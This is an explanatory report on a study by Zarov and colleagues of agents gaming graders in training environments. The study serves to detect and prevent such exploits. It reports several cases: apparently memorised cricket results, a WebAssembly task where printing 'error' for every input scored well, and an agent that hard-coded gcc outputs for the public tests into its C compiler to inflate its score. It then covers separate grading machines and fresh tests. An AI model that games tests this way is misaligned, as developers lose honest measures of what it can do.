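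A model may have learned some answers during its earlier training on text, and hiding them in the environment can't prevent that. In an environment about betting on past cricket matches, agents won 61.8% of their bets, while well-calibrated market odds implied they would win 57.5%. Zarov and colleagues consider this consistent with the model having learned the match results in that earlier training.

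In other cases agents scored well without any leak, because most of the hidden tests had the same answer. One task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level program format. A program that printed "error" for every input got 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. A policy can learn this from scores alone. Zarov and colleagues recommend checking that trivial programs, such as ones that always fail or print nothing, score about zero.

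Zarov and colleagues audited the sessions for known warning signs, such as attempts to read the grader's files, and for many sessions with identical scores. They also reconstructed the work of the three best sessions in each environment. An agent that used an unfamiliar method and got an average score could have escaped notice. They didn't train a second model with the leaks left in place, so their records can't show how much the leaks would have changed the final model.

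### Grading on a separate machine

Some leaks and tampering are possible because the agent works on the same machine that grades it. For example, one test runner read the reward from a file that the agent could create. To prevent this, developers can copy the agent's finished program to a separate machine, add the hidden tests there and run them. The agent then can't read those tests while it works, or alter the software that runs them.

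Zarov and colleagues keep the reference answers on a server, send hidden tests to the agent's machine only when it submits its work, and check from outside whether anyone has replaced files there. They rejected grading on the server itself because the agent's program would then run next to the answers. They also decided that a separate grading machine wasn't enough by itself, since it limits what a program can do while it runs, but the agent may already have built the answers into the program.

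In one task, agents had to write a compiler for the C programming language. They had the public test programs and gcc, an existing compiler that the task needed for its final steps. One agent ran gcc on all the public programs and stored the results in a table inside its own compiler. The grader changed names and spacing in the test programs to catch this, but the table lookup was unaffected. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289. When Zarov and colleagues made deeper changes, such as rewriting constants and adding redundant brackets, the table failed on 98.6% of programs. Moving the original tests to a separate machine would not have stopped this exploit, because the table was part of the submitted compiler. Zarov and colleagues describe generating new test programs for every submission as the complete fix.
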